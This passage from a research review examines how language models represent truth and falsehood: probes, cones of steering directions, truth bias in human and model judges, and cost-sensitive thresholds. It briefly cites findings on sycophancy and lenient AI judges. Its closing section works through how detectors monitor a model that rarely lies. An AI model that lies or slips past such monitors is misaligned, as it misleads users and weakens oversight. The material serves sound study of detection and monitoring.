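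How well true and false statements separate does change, and a single axis can account for that. Suppose statements about facts the model knows lie at the two ends of the axis, and all others lie in the middle. A true statement then ties with a false one only when the model knows neither fact, and half of those ties are ranked correctly by chance. If the model knows 32 percent of the facts, the AUROC is 1 − 0.68²/2, or 0.77, close to the measured 0.79. The same calculation gives 0.78 for OLMo-2-1B, which scored only 0.62, so this explanation doesn't fit every model.

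The calculation also assumes that unknown facts lie in the middle. Vicidomini didn't test this, since every statement had a true or false label. In Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's study, two-class probes confidently classified most statements about invented cities as true or false, which suggests that those statements don't lie in the middle. A single axis may therefore be enough for facts the model has learned but give misleading scores for facts it hasn't.

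### Several directions that control one verdict

In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) found that more than one direction can control a model's verdict. They looked for sets of up to five directions at right angles to each other, and tested mixtures of them. The mixtures form a cone because no direction can have a negative weight.

They trained each direction to do three things:

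- make the model answer "Yes" to a false statement when they added the direction
- make it answer "No" to a true statement when they removed the direction
- leave its responses to unrelated instructions almost unchanged.

To test a cone, they removed random mixtures of its directions from the activations and counted how often a correct answer became wrong. These are the average percentages:

| Model | 1 direction | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
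|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.6 | 45.1 | 67.2 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 97.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100 | 100 | 53.7 | 43.1 | 27.1 |

The larger models have several directions that work, but a single signal is enough to produce this result. Suppose each activation has two numbers, and the model uses only the first, answering "Yes" whenever it is above 1.5. Adding (1, 1) or (1, −1) raises the first number by one, so both directions push the model towards "Yes" even though they are at right angles. Removing either direction from a true statement at (2, 0) lowers the first number to 1, and the answer becomes "No".

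*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) explains why different directions should often steer a model about equally well. Many changes to a model's activations barely affect its output, so adding such a change to a working direction gives another direction that works about as well. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, adding random components at right angles to a truthfulness direction made a negligible difference to the measured behaviour. This may be partly because steering had little effect in the first place. Two truthfulness directions in the Qwen model pointed partly in opposite ways (cosine similarity −0.32) and still gave similar results.

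Yu and colleagues also report that, apart from the first direction in each cone, the directions were almost perpendicular to the difference-of-means direction. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarities were below 10⁻⁸. Random directions in a space of that size would have similarities around 0.01 or 0.02, so the search procedure must have forced the directions to be perpendicular. The angles therefore don't show that the model represents five independent aspects of truth.

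Extra dimensions can also reflect differences between kinds of statement, as the polarity-sensitive direction does. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports both a general truth direction and domain-specific ones, and finds that the domain-specific ones are better for steering. Cho and colleagues found that the directions for two question-answering datasets were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0.08. A model could have one axis for geography and another for medicine, each running from false to true.

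Two signals are separate if one can change while the other stays the same. If truth and falsehood are separate signals, removing the falsehood direction from a false statement should stop the model from rejecting it without making the model accept it, and should have little effect on true statements. The cone experiment couldn't detect this pattern. It trained every direction to favour "Yes", its reported measure covers only true statements, and the models had no way to answer "unknown". The statements were simple claims about cities, chemical elements and animals, with no class for statements neither true nor false.

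A more decisive experiment would repeat Marks and Tegmark's interventions on claims about invented things, with "TRUE", "FALSE" and "UNKNOWN" as the possible answers. If truth and falsehood are opposite ends of one axis, subtracting the truth direction from one of these claims should make the model output "FALSE". If falsehood has its own signal, this subtraction should have much less effect, and only adding the falsehood direction should reliably produce "FALSE".

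## Why might training make falsehood differ from truth?

A language model learns to predict the next token without labels for which sentences are true. Training therefore encourages it to track truth only if doing so improves its predictions. Tracking truth could help if true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a writer who calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat.

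Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, call this the truth co-occurrence hypothesis. They show that this pattern is enough to produce a truth direction in a very small model, but their evidence that real text follows it is thin. In a collection of news articles, about 2 percent of events were labelled "certainly false", and two events from the same article were both labelled false about twice as often as chance predicts. But these labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened. An accurate report that a minister did not resign contains a "false" event, so the figures may only show that negations cluster.

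### What a model gains by tracking truth

Ravfogel and colleagues trained their model on sequences of four tokens, such as "France Paris Japan Tokyo", in which each of two subjects is followed by an answer. Both answers are correct in a fixed share of the sequences and random in the rest.

Suppose that 80 percent of sequences are correct and that there are 100 possible answers. The best predictions for the second answer are:

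| What the model knows about the first answer | Probability of the correct second answer | Probability of each wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (it ignores the first answer) | 80.2% | 0.2% |
| It was correct | 99.75% | 0.0025% |
| It was wrong | 1% | 1% |

If the first answer is wrong, the sequence must be random, so the model should give every possible answer equal probability. A correct first answer still leaves a small chance that the sequence is random, because a random draw is right one time in 100.

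Training penalizes a model by −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. In this example, the average penalty on the second answer is 2.03 bits for a model that ignores the first answer and 1.35 bits for one that uses it. When there are very many possible answers, the reduction depends only on the share of correct sequences. It is 1 bit if half are correct, 0.72 bits if 80 percent are, and 0.08 bits if 99 percent are. Tracking truth therefore reduces the penalty only slightly when falsehoods are rare.

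### How the separation arises

Ravfogel and colleagues worked out the mechanism in a simplified model with one layer. After training, it processes the first two tokens like this:

1. "France" adds its stored answer, "Paris", to the activation and subtracts "France".
2. "Paris" adds the subject it belongs to, "France", and subtracts "Paris".
3. The model averages these contributions at the answer token.
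4. A step called layer normalization rescales the whole activation to a fixed length.

Everything in the first two steps cancels out for "France Paris", but four pieces remain for "France Rome": minus "France", plus "Paris", plus "Italy" and minus "Rome".

Before the last step, no linear probe can separate true statements from false ones, because the remainder points in a different direction for each error. False statements surround the true ones, as in the earlier example of classes that differ in spread.

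Normalization turns this difference in spread into a difference along one direction. Each activation also contains a fixed marker for the token's position. A remainder makes the activation longer, so normalization shrinks the marker more. If every contribution has size 1, the marker's size after normalization is 0.71 for true statements and 0.58 for false ones, so a probe can tell them apart by the marker's size. Normalization also makes the model less confident about the second answer after a false first one, which lowers its prediction error.

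In this model, true and false arise in different ways because only a mismatch leaves anything in the activation. A linear probe would still find a single axis with true at one end and false at the other.

The equations also imply, though Ravfogel and colleagues don't discuss it, that a statement would look exactly like a true one if neither its subject nor its answer had appeared in training. Neither would contribute anything, so there would be no remainder, and the marker would be at 0.71. The Spinozan account predicts this arrangement. If only the subject were new, the marker would be at 0.63, between the values for true and false statements.

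Larger models don't seem to work this simply, since two-class probes did not consistently score Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's statements about invented cities as true.

### Facts first, then truth

Ravfogel and colleagues also trained a version in which the model learned its own token representations and attention, using 512 subjects and sequences that were correct 99 percent of the time. The model memorized the facts within about 1,000 batches. At that stage, it gave the correct second answer a probability near 1 even after a wrong first answer.

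True and false sequences abruptly became linearly separable, but only after about 7,500 batches. Around the same time, the model became less confident after a wrong first answer. The long delay makes sense because tracking truth saves only 0.08 bits when 99 percent of sequences are correct. In this version, the separation never appeared when every sequence was correct.

Larger models show parts of this pattern. Ravfogel and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B two true or two false sentences before a factual statement. The correct ending was about 4.5 times less probable after false sentences than after true ones. Adding a truth direction to the activations tended to make the correct ending more probable, even after false sentences. So this model uses the reliability of earlier sentences, but that doesn't show that its truth direction developed for this purpose.

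They then tested saved training checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, an open model from EleutherAI:

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | AUROC for true or false context |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.75 |
| 80,000 | 82% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 |

Here memorization and separation grew together, without two distinct phases. Ravfogel and colleagues also found no evidence that normalization created the separation in Pythia, where it built up gradually over many layers. Their small model therefore shows one way a truth direction can arise, but it may arise differently in large models.

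### One right answer and many wrong ones

In the small model's training data, a correct first answer predicts a single second answer, while a wrong one predicts no particular answer. The most useful falsehood signal is therefore one that only lowers the model's confidence.

Real falsehoods are more predictable than the uniform errors Ravfogel and colleagues used. People who get Australia's capital wrong usually say Sydney, and conspiracy theories, fairy tales and arithmetic slips are each followed by different kinds of text. A model could therefore predict text better by representing which kind of falsehood it is reading. Training may then produce several signals for falsehood alongside one for truth, though Ravfogel and colleagues could not have observed this with uniform errors.

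Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors*, gave models multiple-choice questions and recorded how active each feed-forward unit was for each option. Most units' activity predicted the correct answer no better than chance, but a few units did much better. Some of these were most active for the correct answer and others were least active for it. Both kinds were concentrated in the middle and final layers.

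We would expect this even if models treated truth and falsehood differently. In these models, a unit's activation is a product of two terms and can be negative. If we reversed the sign of one term and of the vector that the unit adds to the model's activation, the model would compute exactly the same thing, but a unit that was most active for correct answers would become least active for them.

The units also ranked answers only within a question. When Liu and colleagues pooled the best unit's activations across many two-choice questions, the values for correct and incorrect answers overlapped heavily. No fixed level of activity indicated a false answer, although we would expect one if the unit marked false statements in general.

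### Are false statements more scattered?

If there are many ways to be wrong, a model's representations of false statements might vary more than its representations of true ones. The best-known evidence for this comes from *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension* (Yin, Srinivasa and Chang, 2024). Local intrinsic dimension estimates the number of independent directions in which the points near a given point vary. Doubling the radius around a point roughly doubles the number of neighbours if the points lie along a line (one dimension), and roughly quadruples it if they lie on a flat surface (two dimensions).

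The basic estimate of the dimension around a point uses the distances Q₁ to Q_T to its T nearest neighbours, ordered from nearest to furthest. The estimate is 1 divided by the average of ln(Q_T/Q_j) over all the neighbours except the furthest. Neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4 give a dimension of about 1. Neighbours at 3, 3.5 and 4 give about 4.7, because in a space with more dimensions, more of the neighbours lie near the outer edge. Real estimates need far more than three neighbours, and Yin and colleagues used 500.

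Untruthful answers had higher dimensions than truthful ones. On trivia questions, the basic estimate was 12.4 for untruthful answers and 9.4 for truthful ones. On questions about a passage of text, it was 16.6 and 14.5. A refined version of the measure detected untruthful answers with an average AUROC of 0.75 in Llama-2-7B and 0.76 in Llama-2-13B.

Even if this result were general, it would not show that false answers lie further apart. The estimate measures the number of directions in which answers vary, and doubling every distance between them would leave it unchanged. Yin and colleagues also explained the result differently, suggesting that an untruthful answer mixes the patterns of the human-written prompt with those of the model's own text.

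Another weakness is how they labeled answers. They counted an answer as truthful if its wording overlapped enough with a reference answer, so a correct but long-winded answer could count as untruthful.

Later tests showed almost no effect. In *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) labelled answers as correct if they exactly matched the reference, and otherwise had a language model judge them. Local intrinsic dimension had an average AUROC of 0.53 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.56 in Mistral-7B-Instruct. On the trivia dataset that Yin and colleagues had used, it was at chance in both models. Cutting each answer to its first sentence brought the averages to only 0.58 and 0.56. Trained classifiers scored 0.73 and 0.85 on the uncut answers, so the activations did contain information about correctness.

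Cho and colleagues found similar results on TruthfulQA, where local intrinsic dimension had an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.58. The later studies used different models and labels, so we can't tell why they didn't reproduce the 2024 result. But if high dimension were a general property of falsehood, they should have found it too.

Two other studies found more variety in false text, but neither shows that false statements are more scattered in a model's activations:

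- Ricco, Onofri and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations*, had ten models answer each of 200 questions 150 times. Correct answers to a question were generally more alike than wrong ones. They measured this with a separate program that represents the meaning of sentences, so the result is about what the models wrote. Correct answers to one question should be alike, since they all state the same fact.
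- Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues (2026), in *D-Score*, counted how many directions the token activations within a single text spread over. Texts with errors spread over more, but the AUROC was only 0.57 to 0.67. Raimondi and colleagues acknowledge that length or complexity could cause this. They labelled a text as hallucinated if it contained even one error, and longer texts have more chances to contain one.

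The number of possible wrong answers also matters less than it seems for most truth probes, because their datasets typically contain about as many false statements as true ones, on the same topics. For example, the true statements "Paris is in France" and "Lima is in Peru" differ from each other as much as the false statements "Paris is in Peru" and "Lima is in France" do. We would expect false statements to vary more than true ones mainly when a dataset includes many wrong answers to the same question.

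### False, or only surprising?

False sentences usually end less predictably than true ones. For example, people mostly write that Paris is in France, so a model gives "Italy" a lower probability than "France" after "Paris is in". A probe that detected only a word's probability under the model could therefore be mistaken for one that detects truth. Psychologists face the same problem with the N400, a brain response that may reflect an unexpected word rather than a false sentence.

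In Ravfogel and colleagues' small model, truth can't be separated from probability, because the "true" answer is the one that usually follows the subject in the training data. The remainder in the activation is a mismatch between the stored answer and the one in the text. If the training data had usually given Sydney as Australia's capital, "Canberra" would have left the remainder.

Researchers can separate falsity from surprise by using statements where the two disagree:

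| | Likely wording | Unlikely wording |
|---|---|---|
| True | Paris is the capital of France. | Scotland's national animal is the unicorn. |
| False | Sydney is the capital of Australia. | Paris is the capital of Peru. |

A truth signal would group the statements by row, and a surprise signal would group them by column. The researchers would need to check the probability each model assigns to the statements, because a sentence that surprises a person may not have a low probability under the model.

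TruthfulQA partly separates truth from a model's confidence, because its false answers are common misconceptions. Cho and colleagues compared several detectors on it in four models. Token entropy, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, had an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.52. Asking the models whether an answer was true gave 0.44 to 0.64, while probes, which read the models' activations, reached 0.80 to 0.94. On three ordinary question-answering datasets, asking Qwen2-7B worked about as well as probing it. So for ordinary facts, a probe's accuracy doesn't show whether it detects truth or the model's confidence.

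*CrossHallu* (2026) also found that uncertainty does not always distinguish false answers from accurate ones. In Qwen2.5, accurate answers mostly had very low entropy, while false ones more often had high entropy. On an Arabic version of TruthfulQA, however, the entropy of accurate and false answers overlapped substantially in most models.

Cho and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations for their probes' success. A probe that used only answer length had an AUROC of 0.54, and the main probe reached 0.93 on paraphrases that were not in its training data. But their main comparison leaves out the most direct measure of surprise, the probability of the answer itself. Entropy doesn't measure this, since it can be low even when the model gave the actual next token a low probability.

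Probes trained only on TruthfulQA also transferred badly, with average AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on the three ordinary datasets. They may have learned something particular to TruthfulQA, such as the difference in tone between a popular myth and a careful correction. The general truth direction, which works on both affirmative and negated sentences, is better evidence that the signal reflects more than surprise. To rule out surprise, researchers would still need to compare true and false sentences to which the model assigns equal probability.

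### What would show that "true" is the default?

A model might treat statements as true by default and learn to mark only the false ones. Ravfogel and colleagues' small model starts out this way, giving its next answer confidently whether the first was right or wrong. Later it learns to be less confident after a wrong one. But almost all its training data was true, so this default may only reflect that data.

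Four observations would support a default of "true" in a larger model, provided that the statements being compared were equally probable:

- The activations for unfamiliar statements resemble those for true statements and differ from those for false ones.
- Over the course of training, false statements move away from unfamiliar ones, while true statements stay close to them.
- A neutral sentence affects the next prediction as a true sentence does, and only a false sentence lowers the model's confidence.
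- The first three results still hold when most of the training text is false.

The last observation would distinguish a built-in default from a learned expectation. If a model trained mostly on falsehoods marked true statements instead of false ones, its default would depend on its data, as the expectation-violation account predicts for people. Ravfogel and colleagues varied the share of true sequences and reported how well the classes separated, but not which class had moved.

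Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's three-way probe almost never confused statements about invented things with true ones, which counts against the first observation unless the probe was only detecting the invented names. Repeating the test with familiar names in claims the model has never learned would avoid this problem. Running it on Pythia's saved checkpoints would also show whether the representations of true statements or those of false ones moved during training.

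## What follows if wrong rejections and wrong acceptances have different costs?

A judge can accept claims more readily than it rejects them even if it represents truth and falsehood in the same way. A sensible judge considers whether believing a falsehood would do more or less harm than doubting a truth. A tendency to favour one answer is therefore weak evidence about how the judge represents the claim.

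### When to reject a claim

Suppose a claim has probability q of being false. Rejecting a true claim costs Cr, accepting a false one costs Ca, and correct decisions cost nothing. The expected cost of accepting is q × Ca, and the expected cost of rejecting is (1 − q) × Cr. Rejecting is cheaper when

q × Ca > (1 − q) × Cr

which rearranges to

q > Cr / (Cr + Ca)

If the two errors are equally costly, the threshold is 0.5. If rejecting a truth costs 1 and accepting a falsehood costs 4, the threshold is 0.2. We should then reject a claim that has a 30 percent chance of being false, even though it is probably true. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the example of a bank that refuses a large credit card payment even though it is most likely legitimate. Only the ratio of the costs matters, so costs of 10 and 40 give the same threshold as 1 and 4.

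"Reject" here means deciding not to rely on the claim. The bank rejects the payment because the risk is too high, without believing that the payment is fraudulent.

### How base rates enter

The threshold depends on the costs, while the base rate, which here is the share of claims in a setting that are false, affects q, the probability that a particular claim is false. Suppose half of all claims are false, and the evidence about one claim is four times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. The odds of falsehood are then 4 to 1, so q is 0.8. If only 5 percent of claims are false, the same evidence gives odds of 4 × 5/95, or about 0.21, and q is about 0.17. If a wrong rejection costs 1 and a wrong acceptance costs 4, we should reject the claim in the first setting and accept it in the second.

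Elkan gives a general formula for this correction. It assumes that only the base rate differs between the two settings, not what true or false examples look like. The correction matters for truth probes because their training sets usually contain about as many false statements as true ones. If such a probe gives a statement an 80 percent chance of being false, the correction lowers this to 17 percent in a setting where 5 percent of statements are false.

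Elkan also advises moving a classifier's threshold instead of retraining it on a different mix of examples. For the standard methods he examined, changing the mix had little effect on what the classifier learned.

### Why people believe liars

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined experiments in which 24,483 people without training or equipment judged whether strangers were lying. They correctly classified 61 percent of truths and 47 percent of lies, which is 54 percent overall, and judged about 56 percent of statements to be true. Their average sensitivity (d′) was 0.24, and the two accuracy figures imply a criterion of about −0.17, a slight bias towards answering "true".

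People's truth bias had almost no effect on their overall accuracy, which was low because they can barely tell lies from truths. Bond and DePaulo calculate that a judge with a sensitivity of 0.24 could get at most 54.8 percent right when half the statements are lies, and people got 54.5 percent.

Experiments differed more in how readily people answered "true" than in how well they told truths from lies. In experiments where people caught more lies, they also tended to misjudge more truths (the correlation between accuracy on lies and accuracy on truths was −0.53).

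Outside the laboratory, where lies are rarer, such weak evidence should almost never change anyone's mind. If 5 percent of statements are lies and both errors are equally bad, we should reject a statement only when the evidence favours a lie by more than 19 to 1. For a judge with a sensitivity of 0.24, the statement would have to be about 12 standard deviations beyond the midpoint between a typical truth and a typical lie (the natural logarithm of 19, divided by 0.24). Even if believing a lie were four times as bad as doubting a truth, the statement would have to be about 6.5 standard deviations beyond the midpoint. Statements that extreme don't occur in practice, so this judge does best by believing everyone.

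The communication researcher Timothy Levine goes further in his truth-default theory, proposing that people usually don't consider whether a statement is honest. They believe it unless something triggers suspicion, such as an obvious motive to lie. His favourite example is research in which an assistant poses as another participant. Real participants almost never suspect this, so their accuracy at detecting the lie is close to zero, compared with 54 percent when an experimenter asks people to look for lies.

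Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, argues that trust is useful where most communication is honest and being fooled does little harm, and that suspicion is useful where deception is common or dangerous. Making people suspicious improves their accuracy on lies and reduces it on truths by about the same amount. According to the research reviewed in *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?*, trusting people likewise show more truth bias but are no better or worse at telling lies from truths. In both cases, the criterion for judging a statement true changes, but the ability to tell truths from lies (sensitivity) does not.

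Chris Street, who also helped propose the informed Cartesian account, explains truth bias without assuming that people believe statements by default. In *ALIED*, Street (2015) argues that when people lack good evidence about a particular statement, such as a confession that it was a lie, they rely more on what they know about the situation. That usually leads them to guess "true", but police officers, who expect suspects to lie, tend to guess "lie". This is close to the calculation above, in which the answer depends mainly on the base rate when the evidence is weak.

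Street has two main objections to truth-default theory. Its list of triggers is open-ended, so anything that makes someone suspect a lie can count as a trigger after the fact. And if doubt took extra effort, distracted people should doubt less, but in one study suspicious participants made about as many "lie" judgements when distracted as when not. Street and Richardson, in *Lies, Damn Lies, and Expectations*, told people that 20, 50 or 80 percent of the speakers they would hear would be honest. These expectations influenced judgements early, while people were still listening. Levine could reply that mentioning liars is a trigger, which illustrates Street's complaint that the theory is hard to test.

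Street's account has gaps too. It doesn't explain how people combine several clues about a situation, and making people suspicious often only weakens their truth bias, when we might expect the bias to reverse. Levine says he has never found a bias towards "lie" in his own data. People also don't always use the best evidence. In one experiment, participants who knew a speaker's incentives judged almost perfectly, but their accuracy fell to just under 80 percent when they could also see how the speaker behaved.

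Both theories may be right, because they mostly concern different situations. Levine's is strongest when nobody has raised the possibility of a lie, and Street's when someone has asked for a verdict. On either theory, it is sensible to believe people where most of them are honest.

### What rejection costs a person

In *Can Ordinary People Detect Deception After All?*, ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney (2016) point out that someone who wrongly accuses another person of lying may get a reputation for attacking people's characters, and that even a correct accusation can provoke angry denials or end a relationship. They expect people to call out more lies when the harm from being deceived is greater relative to these risks. Bond and DePaulo note that calling a statement a lie implies that the speaker is a liar, which students rated the least desirable of 555 personality traits.

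Social consequences can't fully explain the laboratory results, since participants who watch a recording of a stranger have nobody to offend. ten Brinke and colleagues suggest that people behave as if they were in a real conversation. They also claim that people unconsciously detect lies accurately, but this is disputed. Levine holds the opposite view, that "the human unconscious is a believer."

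Some costs arise even when the rejection is correct. Suppose a colleague says that a meeting is at three o'clock. If you accept this, you can simply turn up. If you reject it, you need a reason for your doubt, another way to find out the time, and something to say to your colleague. We can add these costs to the rule as a fixed amount k, which we pay whenever we reject a claim:

q > (Cr + k) / (Cr + Ca)

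With Cr = 1, Ca = 4 and k = 1, the threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.4. If k is larger than Ca, the threshold is above 1, and rejecting the claim isn't worthwhile even when we are certain it is false. This is why most people would let a friend's polite lie about enjoying dinner pass.

These are consequences of acting on a judgement, and people can avoid most of them by keeping their doubts to themselves. A truth probe measures a model's internal activations rather than its replies, so these consequences give no reason to expect a model to represent falsehood less readily than truth. They can apply to a chatbot's replies, though, because an assistant that contradicts a user usually has to explain why and offer a better answer.

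### One score, one or two thresholds

The harm each kind of error would do affects how we should act on a piece of evidence, but it doesn't change the evidence. If a probe gives a claim a 30 percent chance of being false, a hospital could reject the claim and a quiz website could accept it, using the same probe. A difference in harm therefore justifies moving the threshold on one score, but not adding a second detector for falsehood.

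The same applies if the judge can abstain, for example by passing the claim to a person. If abstaining costs Cs, the cheapest policy is to

- accept the claim when q is below Cs / Ca
- reject it when q is above 1 − Cs / Cr
- abstain in between.

Suppose a wrong rejection has a cost of Cr = 1, a wrong acceptance Ca = 4 and abstaining Cs = 0.4. We should then accept claims whose probability of being false is below 0.1, reject those above 0.6 and abstain on the rest. When the two errors have equal costs, this is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who worked on the problem from the 1950s. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with thresholds of 0.2 and 0.8. The option to abstain adds a second threshold, but both apply to the same probability.

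A single-axis probe would merge no evidence with conflicting evidence, which are Belnap's "neither" and "both". We lose nothing by merging them if we would abstain either way. Merging them is a problem if we could investigate further, because someone with no evidence should look for some, while someone with conflicting evidence should find out which source is wrong.

Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, separate the two situations with a method called conformal prediction. For a truth classifier, it would work like this:

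1. Provisionally label the new statement "true" and measure how unusual it looks among the known examples.
2. Calculate the share of examples that look at least as unusual. This is the p-value for "true".
3. Do the same for "false".
4. Keep every label whose p-value is above a chosen level, such as 0.05.

Like Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's three-way probe, the classifier answers only if exactly one label remains. If both remain, the statement resembles both typical true statements and typical false ones, so the case is ambiguous. If neither remains, the statement resembles nothing in the training data, so the case is new. For example, p-values of 0.40 for both labels would keep both, while p-values of 0.02 would keep neither. A score that measured only the balance between the labels would be the same in both cases.

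Separating the two cases takes a second number, which could measure the total amount of evidence rather than the evidence for falsehood. Separate scores for and against a claim, like Belnap's two records, carry the same information as their difference and their sum. The difference shows which way the evidence points, and the sum shows how much there is. A truth probe together with a probe for missing evidence could therefore separate the two cases.

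Conflicting evidence is common when language models search for information. *ConflictScore* (2026) cites a finding that 25 percent of open-domain questions brought up contradictory evidence, even though the questions were unambiguous. It also cites a finding that leading models often ignored such conflicts and answered too confidently. When *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) gave models conflicting evidence, their confidence tended to fall, but the drop was not statistically significant.

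Models can also mistake missing evidence for evidence against a claim. *LLMpedia* (2026) used a language model to check claims against documents, and warns that a naive judge makes this mistake and so labels too many claims false. It therefore instructs the model to choose from three verdicts and to use "refuted" only when a document contradicts the claim, for example by giving a founding date of 1920 instead of 1850.

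### Which way do models lean?

Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, tested 15 models on 500 true statements and 500 false versions of them. When they asked "Is it true that…?", the models averaged 85.7 percent on true statements and 74.5 percent on false ones. "No" and "undeterminable" both counted as correct for false statements. We can use the published scores to separate each model's sensitivity from its lean:

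| Model | Correct on true claims (%) | Correct on false claims (%) | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 89.8 | 49.4 | 1.3 | −0.64 |
| Llama-3 70B | 91.4 | 79.8 | 2.2 | −0.27 |
| GPT-4o | 95.8 | 91.4 | 3.1 | −0.18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 85.0 | 94.4 | 2.6 | +0.28 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.2 | 96.8 | 2.9 | +0.38 |

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were about equally good at telling true from false, but GPT-4o leaned towards "yes" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaned away from it. Suzgun and colleagues conclude that most models struggle to identify falsehoods. That is fair for GPT-3.5, which failed to reject half of the false claims, but part of the difference in accuracy between true and false claims comes from a model's criterion for saying "yes". These models are more than two years old.

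A larger gap appeared when a user stated a belief and then asked about it: "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?" The correct answer is yes whether or not p is true. Models gave it 92.1 percent of the time when p was true but 54.4 percent when p was false. GPT-4 answered correctly for 22 percent of false beliefs, although it had got 83 percent of false claims right when asked about them directly. Models did better when the false belief belonged to someone called James or Mary, answering correctly about 81 percent of the time.

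It would be a mistake to call this a bias towards truth, since a model that accepted everything would get every one of these questions right. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, found that models tend to answer a different question, namely whether the claim is true. They tested ten open models with 18 ways of expressing a belief and subtracted accuracy on false claims from accuracy on true ones. Depending on the wording, the average gap was:

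- +50 percentage points for "I vaguely remember that…"
- +49 for "I am certain that…"
- +28 for "I believe that…"
- −14 for "I seriously doubt that…"

Fact-checking explains why the gap reverses. If the user says "I seriously doubt that p" and p is false, a model that checks the facts will answer yes because the doubt is justified, and that happens to be correct. If p is true, it will tend to answer no, which is wrong. A general preference for "yes" or "no" would instead affect true and false claims about equally.

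In a sample of the models' written reasoning, 43 percent of responses mainly checked the facts. On false claims, these responses were right 25 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for the others. This is only a correlation, so Nguyen and Salim also changed the instructions. Telling the models not to fact-check raised accuracy on false claims from 48 to 81 percent, averaged over four phrases such as "I believe" and "I think". The same instruction shrank the gap for "I seriously doubt" from about −15 points to −2.5. So the problem is mostly that models misread the task.

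Experiments that use models as lie detectors provide clearer evidence of truth bias. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) cites truth-bias rates of 67 to 99 percent for early models and an average of 59.3 percent for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Truth bias is usually measured as the share of statements judged honest. If these rates use that measure, reasoning models are close to the human average of 56 percent.

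The prompt can also affect whether a model calls a text honest or deceptive. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025), models given a simple prompt tended to call texts honest. Asking for step-by-step reasoning pushed smaller models, especially Mistral-7B, towards "deceptive", but larger models leaned towards "honest" with every type of prompt.

Models that grade other models' work can also be too lenient. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) had models check feedback on 366 incorrect programs written by high-school students. The models recognised more than 96 percent of the valid feedback but less than 25 percent of the invalid feedback. At exactly 96 and 25 percent, sensitivity would be about 1.1 and the criterion about −1.2. The models could partly distinguish valid from invalid feedback, but their criterion for accepting it was very lenient. With an unbiased criterion and the same sensitivity,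 they would get about 70 percent of each kind right.

*Beyond Consensus* reduced this bias by combining several judges and letting a minority of them reject an answer, which worked better than a majority vote. This amounts to scoring each answer by its number of objections and lowering the threshold for rejection. The result was still limited because the judges were poor at spotting invalid feedback.

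A judge that accepts wrong answers more often than it rejects right ones can still understate a model's accuracy. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) considers a judge that accepts 30 percent of wrong answers and rejects 10 percent of right ones. If half of a model's answers are right, the judge accepts 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 30 = 60 percent, which overstates the model's accuracy. If 95 percent are right, it accepts 87 percent, which understates it. The two errors cancel when 75 percent are right. Researchers can correct the result if they estimate both error rates on answers that people have checked.

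*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) compared yes–no questions with other formats and found that, in English, models tended to answer "no" whether it meant agreeing or disagreeing, whereas people tend to agree. It found no clear pattern in German or Polish. If every question in a test used "no" for rejection, a preference for the word could look like a tendency to reject claims.

Whether a model leans towards accepting or rejecting claims depends on the model, the task and the wording. The labels that models overuse in multiple-choice questions vary in the same way.

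### When lies are rare

Base rates matter most when a company monitors a model that rarely lies. Suppose a model gives 10,000 responses, 1 percent of which are lies, and a detector catches 95 percent of the lies but also flags 5 percent of the honest responses:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Honest responses | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

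Only 95 of the 590 flags, about 16 percent, are correct. In a test where half the responses were lies, 95 percent of the flags would be correct. The detector's AUROC would be the same in both settings, so it does not reflect this difference.

Whether to block the flagged responses depends on the costs of the two errors. If blocking an honest response costs 1 and letting a lie through costs 4, blocking a response is worthwhile only if its chance of being a lie is above 0.2. For a flagged response, that chance is only 0.16. Blocking all 590 would cost 515, made up of 495 for the honest responses and 20 for the five missed lies, while letting every response through would cost 400. Blocking becomes worthwhile when a missed lie costs more than about 5.2 times as much as a wrongly blocked response.

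The same detector becomes useful if it abstains on the responses it flags and leaves the verdict to a person. If each review costs 0.1 and the reviewer is always right, reviewing all 590 flagged responses costs 59. The five missed lies add 20, for a total of 79.

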